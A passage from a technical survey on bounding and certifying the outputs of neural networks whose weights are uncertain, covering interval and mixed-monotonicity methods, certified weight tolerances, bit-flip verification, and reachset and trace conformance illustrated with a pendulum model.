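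*Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) had already compared mixed monotonicity with five other interval-based tools on networks with fixed weights. ESIP often does better than mixed monotonicity in that setting.

Uncertain weights remove this advantage. A first-layer formula now contains products such as w·x, where both factors are unknown. The second layer multiplies these by its own unknown weights, giving products such as v·w·x, and each further layer adds another factor. The formulas become multilinear, meaning linear in each variable only when the others are fixed. Each neuron also combines the terms from every neuron in the previous layer, so with n neurons per layer, the number of terms grows about n-fold with each layer.

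Meyer's implementation stores the coefficients in a table that grows even faster, by a factor of about n² per layer. With 20 neurons per layer, the table for the third layer would take 215 GB. Nearly all of its cells would be empty, because a neuron in that layer has only about 20³ = 8,000 products of three or more factors. A more compact format would need fewer than 200,000 coefficients for the whole layer, but that number would still grow 20-fold with each layer, and the coefficients would take about 200 GB by the seventh. The linear bounds of Wicker and colleagues avoid this growth by immediately replacing every product with a linear formula.

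Meyer also leaves the proof that the adapted ESIP is sound for future work.

### Results on random networks

Meyer compared the two methods on ReLU networks with 20 neurons in every layer, including the input and output layers. For each depth, Meyer generated ten networks, giving every input, weight and bias random bounds within [−1, 1]. The width in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared widths of the 20 output intervals. Each figure is an average over the ten networks of that depth, and the computations ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

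| Layers | Width, mixed monotonicity | Width, ESIP | Time, mixed monotonicity | Time, ESIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 0.067 s | 0.79 s |
| 2 | 201 | 263 | 0.25 s | 368 s |
| 3 | 2,144 | out of memory | 0.64 s | – |
| 4 | 21,796 | – | 1.4 s | – |
| 5 | 284,625 | – | 2.5 s | – |
| 6 | 2,866,970 | – | 4.2 s | – |
| 10 | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ | – | 18 s | – |

At two layers, ESIP's bounds were about 30% wider and took roughly 1,500 times as long.

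The tie at one layer is a little odd. Each weight and each input appears only once in a neuron's sum, so ESIP should find the exact range for one layer. The corner rule should do worse whenever a weight can change sign, as it did for w·x. The tie may arise because Meyer's code also uses the plain interval bounds, which the algorithm computes anyway.

The width grew about elevenfold per layer on average. Much of this growth may be real. Consider a network with 20 neurons per layer in which every input is 1, every bias is 0 and every weight lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. If all the weights are 0.5, each neuron outputs 10 in the first layer, 100 in the second and 10¹⁰ in the tenth. These outputs are reachable, so any sound method has to include them. Meyer reports neither the true ranges nor any sampled outputs, so we can't tell how much of the 4.4 × 10¹⁰ is conservatism.

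Random bounds within [−1, 1] are also very wide for weights. Many such intervals include both positive and negative values, and chips are built to much tighter tolerances. With a range such as 0.48 to 0.52, the weight's sign is fixed and the corner rule needs far fewer corrections. We therefore can't infer much from the experiment about how tight the bounds would be for realistic tolerances.

A bigger gap is that the experiment omits plain interval arithmetic, which is much faster than either method and gives the exact range of each output for a single layer. So the results show that mixed monotonicity beats a method Meyer adapted for the comparison, but not that it beats the simplest method available.

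### The cost for larger networks

Meyer measured the time and memory needed for SiLU networks with up to 10 layers and 100 neurons per layer. Bounding the outputs of the largest network, which had about 101,000 uncertain weights and biases, took 47 minutes and 901 MB. With n neurons in each of L layers, the time grew roughly as n³L³ and the memory as n³L². Meyer estimated these rates from the measurements and did not derive them.

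Counting the Jacobian entries confirms the memory rate. A stretch of m layers has about mn² weights and n outputs, so its Jacobian has about mn³ entries. At the last layer, the algorithm needs one Jacobian for each starting layer, or about n³L(L + 1)/2 entries in total. For 10 layers of 100 neurons, that is 55 million entries. Each entry has two 8-byte bounds, so the total is 880 MB.

Polynomial growth is much better than ESIP's exponential growth, but n³ still rises quickly. If the measured rates continued, a network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons would take about a month and 900 GB.

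### Was the problem new?

Meyer reports knowing of no earlier work on this problem for ordinary layered networks. The closest work Meyer cites is a 2014 paper by Zuo and colleagues on networks that evolve in continuous time.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal had already tackled the same problem for ReLU networks in 2020 with their interval neural networks. That year, Wicker and colleagues applied their bounds to networks with over a million parameters, about ten times as many as Meyer's largest network. In one test, they used interval arithmetic on 100 images of handwritten digits and a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For more than half of the images, they proved that a randomly drawn network had a probability above 0.9 of keeping its classification under every small pixel change they allowed. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*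 (2021) had also bounded how far a classifier's scores can shift when its weights move within a box.

Earlier methods had addressed this problem. The main advantage of the new one is that it handles activation functions that both rise and fall.

### Later methods

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adapts CROWN, a widely used method for networks with fixed weights, to interval weights. CROWN builds a linear bound by working backward from the output to the input. With interval weights, the coefficients of this bound become intervals, so the formula stays linear and its size stays manageable. The running time grows as L²n³, one factor of L less than Meyer measured for mixed monotonicity.

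The adapted CROWN doesn't always give tighter bounds than plain interval arithmetic. When we multiply three interval matrices, the result depends on which two we multiply first. Interval arithmetic starts at the input and CROWN starts at the output, so they can lose precision in different places. Sosnin and colleagues found that CROWN tended to be tighter for deeper networks, while intervals could be tighter for shallow, wide ones. They compute both and keep the tighter bound. They also note that both kinds of bound tend to weaken exponentially with depth, a weakness Meyer's method shares.

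Like *Abstract Gradient Training*, they use the bounds to find the weights that training on tampered data could produce. Meyer had a similar application in mind, safe training, which looks for ranges of weights in which every network satisfies a given property. But bounding each weight separately assumes that the tampering is as bad as possible for every weight at once, which no real attack could achieve.

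Interval weights are also useful when a company retrains its model. Someone refused a loan might receive a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to their application that would have led to approval. If retraining shifts the weights slightly, that change may no longer lead to approval. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) checks the advice against all the shifted models at once by giving every weight an interval. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proves that deciding whether some allowed shift breaks the advice is NP-complete. The input is a single, exact application, so uncertain weights alone make the problem hard.

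Meyer's 2024 slides, *Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab*, propose combining mixed monotonicity with methods that shrink a network by merging neurons, since merging produces interval weights. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) extends mixed monotonicity to neural ODEs, which replace the sequence of layers with a differential equation.

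Fingerhut and colleagues design the network around the method. Their network consists of two subnetworks whose weights are never negative, and its output is the first minus the second. Each subnetwork's output never decreases when an input increases, so running both at two opposite corners of the input box bounds the network's output without derivatives. They also penalise wide bounds during training. On networks of this kind with eight layers, their bounds were about 5% wider than the range of sampled outputs, compared with 44% for zonotopes, and took about a thirtieth of the time to compute. With only two layers, however, their bounds were almost six times as wide as the sampled range, while zonotope bounds on an ordinary network were only 8% wider than that network's sampled range.

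Fingerhut and colleagues consider only uncertain inputs, but their design could also work for uncertain weights. If the inputs and activations are also nonnegative, raising a weight or bias never lowers a subnetwork's output. Two runs would then give each subnetwork's exact range, however many of its weights were uncertain.

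## How far weights may move before a prediction changes

The methods so far take an uncertainty set for the weights and bound the outputs. Chip designers often have the opposite problem, because they know which outputs are acceptable and need to find out how precise the weights must be. We look for the largest set of weights for which the network's outputs are provably acceptable. If that set is a box in which each weight may move by up to d, then d is a certified weight tolerance.

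### Searching for a tolerance

We start with a guess for d, put a box of that size around the trained weights, and compute an enclosure of the outputs. If the enclosure meets the requirement, we try a larger d, and if not, a smaller one. Bisection keeps one value of d that works and one that fails, and tests the midpoint. Each test halves the gap, so 20 tests shrink it by a factor of about a million.

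Take the three-neuron network again, with y = ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x − 1) and x in [1, 2]. Suppose the trained weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, each uncertain by d, and y must be at least 0.5. In interval arithmetic, the first neuron is at least 1 − d and the second is at most 2(0.5 + d) − 1 = 2d, so

y ≥ 1 − 3d.

The bound is 0.7 at d = 0.1, which passes, and 0.4 at d = 0.2, which fails. The midpoint, d = 0.15, gives 0.55 and passes, and the next midpoint, d = 0.175, gives 0.475 and fails. The search converges to d = 1/6.

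The true limit is more than twice as high. For every x, the worst weights are w₁ = 1 − d and w₂ = 0.5 + d. With these weights, y rises with x until the second neuron turns on, then follows another straight line, so the minimum of y is at x = 1 or x = 2. It equals 1 − d at x = 1 and 2(1 − d) − 2d = 2 − 4d at x = 2. Both are at least 0.5 as long as d ≤ 0.375.

The other methods from the previous sections land in between:

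| Method | Largest d it certifies |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.167 |
| Linear bounds | 0.273 |
| Intervals, with the range of x split at 1.5 | 0.286 |
| Mixed monotonicity | 0.333 |
| True limit | 0.375 |

Mixed monotonicity is exact up to d = 0.25. Beyond that, y can fall as x rises, and the method has to subtract a correction.

A certified tolerance is therefore a lower bound on the real one. At d = 0.2, for example, the search fails even though y never drops below 0.8. For an upper bound, we need specific weights that break the requirement.

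Using the same d for both weights also makes the safe box smaller than it could be. If w₁ may move by d₁ and w₂ by d₂, interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 1 − d₁ − 2d₂, so every pair with d₁ + 2d₂ ≤ 0.5 is safe. Choosing d₁ = 0.25 and d₂ = 0.125 gives a box with 12.5% more area than d₁ = d₂ = 1/6. This requirement only limits how far w₁ can fall and w₂ can rise, since moving either weight the other way never lowers y.

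### Tolerances for trained classifiers

In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of search to image classifiers. The input is one exact image, and the correct class must keep the highest score.

Weng and colleagues start with uncertainty in a single layer. The earlier layers are exact, so the activations entering the uncertain layer are known and its weighted sums are linear in the uncertain weights. The later layers also have exact weights, so only their ReLUs need enclosing. Each is enclosed by the same pair of parallel lines that the zonotope method uses. This gives a formula for the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class. Bisection then finds the largest tolerance at which the correct class's lowest score still exceeds the highest score of every other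 class. Bounding the scores separately loses some precision, because a weight change that lowers the correct score may lower the others too. For uncertainty in several layers, they combine these formulas with interval arithmetic.

They compared the tolerances with an attack that changes weights in order to misclassify chosen images while leaving other images alone. These are the results for the last four layers of a ten-layer network that reads handwritten digits:

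| Layer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified tolerance | 0.000002 | 0.000026 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
| Largest weight change in the attack | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.073 |

The attack needed a weight change about nine times the certified tolerance in the last layer, and about 21,000 times the tolerance in layer 7. Between those layers, the tolerance falls by a factor of about 4,000, while the attack size falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues conclude from the two declines that earlier layers are more vulnerable. But most of the fall in tolerance is probably due to conservatism, which they also note builds up as the bounds pass through more layers. The attack sizes aren't true limits either, because a smaller change might be enough to alter a single prediction.

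Certified tolerances can be useful even when they are loose. To fit a network onto a phone, engineers often quantize it, which means rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. Weng and colleagues limited how far rounding could move the weights, using the median certified tolerance over 100 training images as the threshold. On photographs of house numbers, this raised the test accuracy of quantized eight-layer networks by around 10%. The threshold doesn't guarantee that predictions stay the same, since half of those images have tolerances below the median.

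Deriving such formulas by hand for every type of network takes a lot of work. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated the derivation in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Their software represents a network as a graph of operations. Weights and inputs are the same kind of starting node in this graph, and any of them can be uncertain. The software extends CROWN, the backward method from the previous section, to any such graph. Uncertain weights need only one extra rule, for multiplying two uncertain quantities.

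Xu and colleagues used this to train networks whose performance changes little when their weights move. They minimised a proven upper bound on the loss, a measure of error, over all nearby weights, whereas ordinary training minimises the loss at the current weights. They trained small three-layer networks on 10% or 1% of two image datasets, then bounded how much the loss could rise if each layer's weights moved by up to 1% of their overall size. With 10% of the digit data, the bound was between 2.8 and 4.6 after ordinary training and between 1.0 and 1.8 after the new training. Part of this improvement may be because the new networks are easier to bound, though plots of the loss around their trained weights also looked flatter. Test accuracy also tended to be better, but Xu and colleagues say side effects of the training method might explain this.

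Tolerances computed separately for each layer or weight may not hold when several change at once. In the three-neuron network, w₁ alone can safely fall by 0.5 and w₂ alone can safely rise by 0.75. If both happen, the output at x = 2 is −0.5. Relaxing every weight at once requires a tolerance computed for all of them together.

### Choosing the shape of the box

A box with its own width for every weight has too many dimensions for bisection. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) use gradient-based optimisation, the kind of method used to train networks. To update a model for a new task without losing its performance on an old one, they look for the largest box around the current weights in which every network keeps a required accuracy on the old task.

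The optimisation alternates between adjusting the weight intervals and adjusting a penalty. The first step moves the ends of the intervals to maximise the size of the box they form, minus the penalty if the interval bounds violate the accuracy requirement. The second step raises the penalty while the requirement is violated. Accuracy changes abruptly when a prediction changes, so the search uses a smooth substitute, and a final check certifies the real accuracy. Anyone who later trains the model on new data moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end, which preserves the guarantee for any new data and training method.

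The accuracy guarantee comes from a finite sample, so it needs a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 independent examples that were not used to choose the box, a margin of about 1.2 percentage points gives 95% confidence.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that boxes from early in the search left the most room for learning the next task. Later boxes were larger, apparently because the search kept widening the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output while holding the important weights almost fixed. So they save several boxes during the search and choose among them during later training.

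In 100 runs with a small network on digits that arrived two at a time, the method performed competitively with methods that offer no guarantee. Its bounds were less prone to collapse than those of InterContiNet, an earlier method that starts with wide weight intervals and shrinks them. Because interval bounds loosen with depth, the early layers of a deep network may get almost no room to move. For ResNet18, a larger image network, only the last layer could change after the first task.

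### Adding up safe boxes

For Bayesian neural networks, Wicker and colleagues add up the probabilities of many safe weight boxes instead of looking for one large box. The boxes must not overlap, or the sum would count some weights twice. If the weights are independent and normally distributed, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls in its interval.

Wider boxes contain more probability but are more likely to fail the safety check. For a digit network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the guaranteed probability was within 5% of an estimate from 500 randomly drawn networks, although the allowed change to each pixel was only 0.001.

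*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the product of the weights' probabilities becomes a problem in large networks. An interval that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean contains a weight with probability 0.9973. A box made of these intervals has a probability of about 7% for 1,000 weights (0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰) and about two in a trillion for 10,000. To reach 90% with a million weights, a single box would have to extend about 5.3 standard deviations in every direction and still pass the safety check. This is possible only if the distribution is narrow compared with the network's tolerance.

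The 2024 paper describes two algorithms that grow the boxes instead of fixing their size in advance, and proves that these algorithms give tighter lower bounds from the same sampled weights. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also collects boxes in which every network is provably unsafe. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.05, the true probability of safety lies between 0.8 and 0.95. A large gap between the two bounds means that most of the uncertainty comes from the method.

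### A large change in one weight

Manufacturing errors shift every weight slightly, but a memory error can change a single weight a lot. Quantized networks store their weights as small whole numbers, and flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight of 85 changes it to −43. Attackers can cause such flips in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) check whether a network's classification can change for any input in a given region when an attacker flips a limited number of bits in its weights or biases. By default, they assume the attacker can alter only one weight or bias. Flipping up to four bits of an 8-bit weight can produce 162 different values, so testing each one separately takes a long time. They instead replace these values with one interval, compute an enclosure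 of the network's outputs, and repeat this for every other weight and bias.

The interval also contains values that no allowed flip can produce. With four bits, a stored weight of −1 can become 7, −5, −3 or −2 after one flip. The interval from −5 to 7 contains 13 whole numbers, but only five of them are possible, including the original. Zhang and colleagues reduce this overestimate by splitting the interval. They pass any weights that remain unproved to an exact solver, so the method always reaches a verdict given enough time.

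Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, using 4 to 8 bits per weight and up to four flipped bits. Computing the enclosures was up to 30 times faster than checking each altered network separately and proved a similar number of cases. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so the exact solver may take exponential time.

### The smallest change that alters an output

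We can also bound the limit from above by finding the smallest weight change that produces a given wrong output. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives a formula for this smallest change when only one layer changes.

For a single input, let a be the list of activations entering the layer, and let v be the change in the layer's weighted sums that would produce the wrong output. The weight change ΔW has to satisfy ΔW·a = v. Many choices of ΔW do, and the one with the smallest sum of squares is

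ΔW = v aᵀ / |a|², with size |v| / |a|.

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and aᵀ is a written as a row. Each weight changes in proportion to the activation it multiplies. A layer is therefore sensitive if a small change in its sums is enough to change the output, or if the activations entering it are large. For several inputs at once, a matrix called the pseudoinverse replaces aᵀ/|a|².

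In the three-neuron network at x = 2, we can lower y from 2 to 0.5 by reducing the first neuron's sum by 0.75 and raising the second's by 0.75. Dividing these changes by the input, 2, gives weight changes of −0.375 and 0.375, which exactly match the true limit found above.

But we had to choose how to divide the change between the two neurons. The theorem avoids this choice by assuming that the later layers are locally invertible, so that the desired output determines the sums. ReLU networks often violate this assumption, because an inactive neuron gives the same output for every negative sum. The formula then still gives a change that works, so the size of that change is an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that works.

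Evans and Tanner also prove a lower bound that allows changes in several layers. Let γ be the margin by which the correct class wins, and suppose that moving the weights by a distance r moves the list of scores by at most Lr. The quickest way to close the margin is to lower the winning score and raise the runner-up equally, which moves the scores by γ/√2. Any weight change that alters the prediction therefore has a size of at least

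γ / (√2·L).

With γ = 3 and L = 10, the tolerance is about 0.21. Evans and Tanner estimate L for trained networks in their experiments, and an estimate that is too low would make the tolerance too high. L can also grow with the weights, because the weights of different layers are multiplied together, so the chosen value has to hold over the whole region we want to certify.

These sizes are square roots of sums of squares, so they can't be compared directly with a tolerance per weight. If each of a million weights moves by d, the total size is 1,000d. A certified distance of 0.21 then guarantees a tolerance of only 0.00021 per weight.

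### Does random noise make exact verification easy?

Finding the exact tolerance is at least as hard as ordinary verification (the case d = 0), which is NP-hard. But the networks used in hardness proofs are artificial and may depend on precisely chosen weights. Real weights contain small random errors, and we might hope that these remove the difficulty.

Researchers call this kind of question smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the worst possible problem, random noise then changes its numbers slightly, and we ask how long an algorithm takes on average over the noise. It explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite being slow in the worst case.

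Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that unless NP is contained in BPP, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network, even when random noise is added to the weights and biases. The noise is independent for each weight and bias and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error, and most researchers doubt that it contains NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons each have at most three inputs.

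The proof builds a network from a logic puzzle with m clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold. Each network input represents a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, three ReLUs add 1/3 to the output for every statement that holds, and a fourth subtracts the excess if more than one does. Each clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Fractional inputs never give a larger output than the best choice of zeros and ones.

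It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles that can be solved completely from those in which every attempt violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The network's largest output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second. A safety limit halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 (about 0.0167m) on either side, while the noise is expected to change the output by at most about 0.009m. The margin and the noise bound both grow in proportion to m, so the expected effect of the noise stays below the margin in larger networks, and the chance that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised method for telling the two kinds of puzzle apart.

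The margin is less than twice the expected effect of the noise, so the argument fails if the noise is twice as strong. The hypothetical chip weight from the background section, which ranges from 0.48 to 0.52, can be off by about 40 times the theorem's standard deviation.

The verifier in the theorem also knows the noisy weights exactly, so it checks a single network, like a chip whose weights someone has measured, rather than every chip the factory might produce. Soltanalian's theorem shows only that some networks stay hard to verify, not that trained networks usually are. It also places no limit on enclosures, which need not be exact.

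## A pendulum model and the definition of reachset conformance

Every proof so far depends on an assumed uncertainty set. To check this assumption, we have to compare the model with the system it describes, such as a chip, a car or a robot. A conformance relation specifies how closely the two must match for a property proved about the model to hold for the real system. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three of these relations and uses a pendulum as its running example.

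The pendulum has an angle φ and an angular velocity ω, which change in time steps of length Δt:

φₖ₊₁ = φₖ + Δt·ωₖ + wₖ

ωₖ₊₁ = ωₖ + Δt·(τₖ − (g/ℓ) sin φₖ)

yₖ = φₖ + vₖ

Here τ is a scaled motor torque, g is gravitational acceleration and ℓ is the pendulum's length. The disturbance w shifts the angle, and the noise v distorts the sensor's reading y, which is the output. A test case consists of a planned starting state and planned inputs. Because the disturbances and the noise vary, the same test case can produce different series of outputs, called traces.

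Suppose the pendulum hangs at rest with no torque and no noise, and the only uncertainty is a disturbance w₀ in the first step, which is either −a or a. The disturbance moves the angle to w₀. The velocity is still zero after that step, because gravity doesn't turn a pendulum that hangs straight down, so the angle is the same one step later. The readings are y₁ = y₂ = w₀, and the only possible traces are (a, a) and (−a, −a).

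The reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps. These two sets alone don't rule out the trace (a, −a), although the pendulum can't produce it. The second reading can be −a only if w₀ = −a, which makes the first reading −a too. This is the dependency problem again, between time steps instead of neurons.

### Three conformance relations

Yₖ(S, m) is the reachable set of S at step k in test case m, and T(S, m) is the set of all output traces of S in that test case. J(S, m) is the set of joint traces, which list the internal states as well as the outputs. The symbol ⊆ means that one set is contained in another.

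| Relation | Condition for every test case m | What carries over from model to system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Yₖ(system, m) ⊆ Yₖ(model, m) at every step k | Limits on the output at each step, such as "the reading never exceeds 0.15" |
| Trace conformance | T(system, m) ⊆ T(model, m) | Also rules that connect several steps, such as "a reading above 0.1 is always followed by a lower one" |
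| Simulation conformance | J(system, m) ⊆ J(model, m) | Also properties of the internal state, such as "the angular velocity never exceeds 2" |

With trace conformance, any property of the outputs written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences, carries over from the model to the real system. Reachset conformance carries over only properties written in reachset temporal logic, a more limited language that can refer only to the reachable sets.

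The pendulum shows how the relations differ. Suppose a flawed model always adds a second disturbance, w₁ = −2w₀, after the first, so that its only traces are (a, −a) and (−a, a). At each of the two steps its reachable set is {−a, a}, the same as the real pendulum's, so it satisfies reachset conformance over these steps even though it shares no trace with the real pendulum. We could use this model to prove that no reading exceeds a, which is also true of the real pendulum, but we could also prove that the pendulum always changes sides between the two readings, which is false.

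In another flawed model, the pendulum always hangs straight down, but the sensor noise can take any value between −a and a at each step. This model can produce (a, a) and (−a, −a), so it satisfies trace conformance over these steps, even though the real pendulum doesn't always hang straight down. Simulation conformance rules this model out because it also compares the states. Checking simulation conformance requires measurements of the states, which are often unavailable for a physical machine but are available when the "system" is itself a detailed simulation.

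Any model that satisfies trace conformance also satisfies reachset conformance, as Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016) proved in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*. If the system can produce an output at some step, that output belongs to one of the system's traces. The model can produce the same trace, so it can produce the same output at that step. The reverse isn't true in general. In their counterexample, the system's output is a sine wave with amplitude 0.5 and the model's output is an unknown constant between −1 and 1. The model's reachable set always contains the system's, but none of the model's traces is a sine wave. The reverse holds for a model with no uncertainty, because it has only one trace per test case.

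Roehm and colleagues preferred the weaker relation for safety proofs. They argued that trace conformance is stricter than safety requires and that meeting it usually leads to bloated models. Lützow and colleagues did not see this bloating with a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than in the model. They fitted models to 200 traces, tested them on new traces, and repeated this 50 times. The reachset-conformant models contained every reading in 99% of the new test cases, but reproduced none of the new traces as a whole. The trace-conformant models reproduced 98% of them, and their reachable sets were almost the same size. Fitting them was also faster, at 0.19 seconds instead of 0.88. For a simulated drone, however, simulation conformance made the sets about 67% larger.

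### Carrying a safety proof over to the real system

To prove that a real system never produces an unsafe output, we need two inclusions:

system's reachable set ⊆ model's reachable set ⊆ computed enclosure

The left inclusion is reachset conformance, and the right one is soundness, which the methods in the earlier sections provide. Together they imply that the enclosure contains all outputs of the real system, so if the enclosure does not intersect the unsafe set, none of those outputs are unsafe.

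The proof fails if either inclusion fails. Suppose readings of 0.15 or more are unsafe and the real pendulum can reach 0.16. If the model only allows readings up to 0.1, a sound method might return the enclosure from −0.12 to 0.12, which doesn't intersect the unsafe set. The computation is correct, but it doesn't prove that the real pendulum is safe, because the model doesn't conform.

Now suppose a better model allows readings up to 0.2, which covers the real pendulum, but we estimate the model's reachable set from a few random simulations. If the largest simulated reading is 0.14, we would again conclude the pendulum is safe. This time the model conforms, but the set we computed doesn't enclose the model's outputs.

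Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, describe reachset conformance as both necessary and sufficient for carrying over every safety property from the model to the system. It is necessary because, if the system can produce an output that the model can't, we can define only that output as unsafe, and the resulting safety property holds for the model but not for the system.

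A subtler problem arises when an engineer checks conformance with one algorithm and safety with another. The exact reachable set of a model is often impossible to compute, so the engineer may compare measurements with an enclosure of it. Suppose the model's readings reach at most 0.12, the enclosure extends to 0.14, and the real pendulum has produced a reading of 0.13. The model appears to conform because the measurement lies in the enclosure. If a more precise algorithm later encloses the same model's readings between −0.125 and 0.125, the engineer will wrongly conclude that the real pendulum can't produce a reading of 0.13.

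Lützow and Althoff avoid this by requiring the safety proof to use the same algorithm as the conformance check, or one that gives larger sets. The newer method of Lützow and colleagues instead compares measurements with a set that lies inside the model's reachable set. Any measurement in that inner set is an output the model can produce, so the set computed by any sound algorithm will contain it.

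### What measurements can and cannot show

The full definition of reachset conformance covers every possible test case and everything the real system could do in each of them. Nobody can compute the reachable set of a physical object, and there are usually infinitely many test cases. What engineers can check is data-driven reachset conformance:

yₖ(m) lies in Yₖ(model, m) for every test case m that they ran and every time step k that they measured.

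The other two relations have data-driven versions too. Trace conformance requires a single choice of starting state, disturbances and noise to reproduce all the readings in a test case, whereas reachset conformance allows a different choice for each reading. For simulation conformance, it is enough to check that the model can produce the current output and the next state from each measured state, because a system's future depends on its past only through its current state.

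One measurement outside the model's reachable set refutes both the full and the data-driven version of conformance. No finite number of measurements inside the set proves the full version, because an untested case, or another run of a tested one, may produce a measurement outside it. In the pendulum example, if w₀ happened to be a in the first ten runs, the data would fit a model in which w₀ is always a, but the eleventh run could refute that model. More measurements can increase our confidence, and under some assumptions about how the test cases were chosen, we can use statistics to put a lower bound on the probability that the next measurement will fit.

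Sensor errors complicate refutation because the true output may be inside the model's reachable set even if the reading lies just outside it. Roehm and colleagues therefore count a reading as a counterexample only if every output within the maximum sensor error of the reading lies outside an enclosure of the reachable set. A loose enclosure never causes a conformant model to be rejected, but it can keep a nonconformant one from being detected. Alternatively, the model can include the sensor noise, as the pendulum model does with v. The guarantee then applies to the sensor's readings and not to the true angle.

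Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, distinguish between checking whether existing measurements fit a model and deciding which new measurements to take. Checking is straightforward, but choosing new measurements is harder because the tests should be the ones most likely to expose a fault, and there is usually no clear definition of how many are enough.

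### Why the sets must also be small

A model that allows every possible output conforms to every system. But such a model can't prove anything safe. Rausch and Oehlerking describe the choice of a model as a trade-off between how robustly it conforms and how useful it is. The usual solution is to look for the smallest sets that still fit the data:

minimise the total size of the sets Yₖ(model, m), subject to every measured yₖ(m) lying in its set.

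Lützow and colleagues turn this into a linear program by using zonotopes with a fixed shape and variable scale. They minimise the size of the reachable sets rather than the size of the disturbances, because some disturbances affect the output much more than others. For example, an error in the pendulum's starting velocity moves the angle a little further with each of the first few steps, while measurement noise affects only one reading.

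The result is the smallest only among the models considered. If the equations leave out something important, the uncertainty sets have to grow to cover it. In the pendulum experiment, the sets had to cover the 5% error in length as well as the real disturbances. A better nominal model, meaning the equations without any uncertainty, might have given smaller sets. So conformance doesn't show that the equations are right, and the uncertainty sets needn't match the physical causes of the deviations.

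### What this means for a neural network

Lützow and colleagues define the relations for systems that change over time. We can deduce from their definitions how the relations apply to a feedforward network, which the background section describes.

If a test case is a single input x, the network produces a single output, so each trace has only one entry. The set of traces is then the reachable set { Φ(x, θ) : θ in Θ }, so reachset and trace conformance are equivalent. A network with uncertain weights conforms if, for every input, its reachable set contains every output the real device can produce. If the output is a list of numbers, the reachable set must contain the whole list. Checking each number separately would be a weaker test.

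The reachset and trace tests differ again when one chip processes a series of inputs, because its weights stay roughly the same. Take a single neuron, y = ReLU(wx), whose weight lies between 0.48 and 0.52. For the inputs 1 and 2, its reachable sets are [0.48, 0.52] and [0.96, 1.04]. Suppose we measure 0.52 and then 0.96 on the same chip. Both readings lie in their sets, so the model passes the reachset test. But the first reading requires a weight of 0.52 and the second a weight of 0.48. No fixed weight gives both, so the model fails the trace test. Perhaps the weight drifts with temperature, or the circuit doesn't compute exactly this formula.

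Reachset conformance is enough if we only need to prove that no output exceeds 1.1. But a guarantee that compares two outputs of the same chip could be wrong, because under the model the second reading always exceeds the first by at least 0.48, while the measured difference is only 0.44. Calibration can go wrong for the same reason. An engineer who sees the first reading, concludes that the weight is 0.52 and predicts 1.04 for the second input will be off by 0.08, the full width of the reachable set.

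When measurements come from several chips, trace conformance requires each chip to have one set of weights in Θ that explains all of its readings, but the weights may differ between chips.

### Where the idea came from

Reachset conformance began with automated cars. In *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models for the Safety Verification*, Althoff and Dolan (2012) wanted a car to verify each planned manoeuvre while driving, which left time only for a simple model with six state variables and each pair of wheels combined into one. To make up for what it omitted, they added disturbances and enlarged the set of starting states. They then compared the simple model with a model of a BMW 320i that had 28 state variables and included the suspension and the forces on each tyre.

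They called the property they wanted "behavior inclusion". The reachable set of the detailed model was too hard to compute, so they looked for counterexamples with random simulations that concentrated on unexplored states. They tested an evasive manoeuvre, cornering, and the moose test, in which a car swerves suddenly around an obstacle. If intensive testing found no counterexample, they assumed that the simple model covered the detailed one.

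Roehm and colleagues gave the property its current name and first formal definition, and proved that it carries over safety. They also improved the search for counterexamples. Althoff and Dolan had checked whether simulated states lay in a box around the simple model's reachable set, which can miss states that are inside the box but outside the set. In the background section, for example, the pair (x + 2, x + 3) with x between −1 and 1 formed a line segment from (1, 2) to (3, 4). The point (1, 4) lies in the box around this segment but far from the segment.

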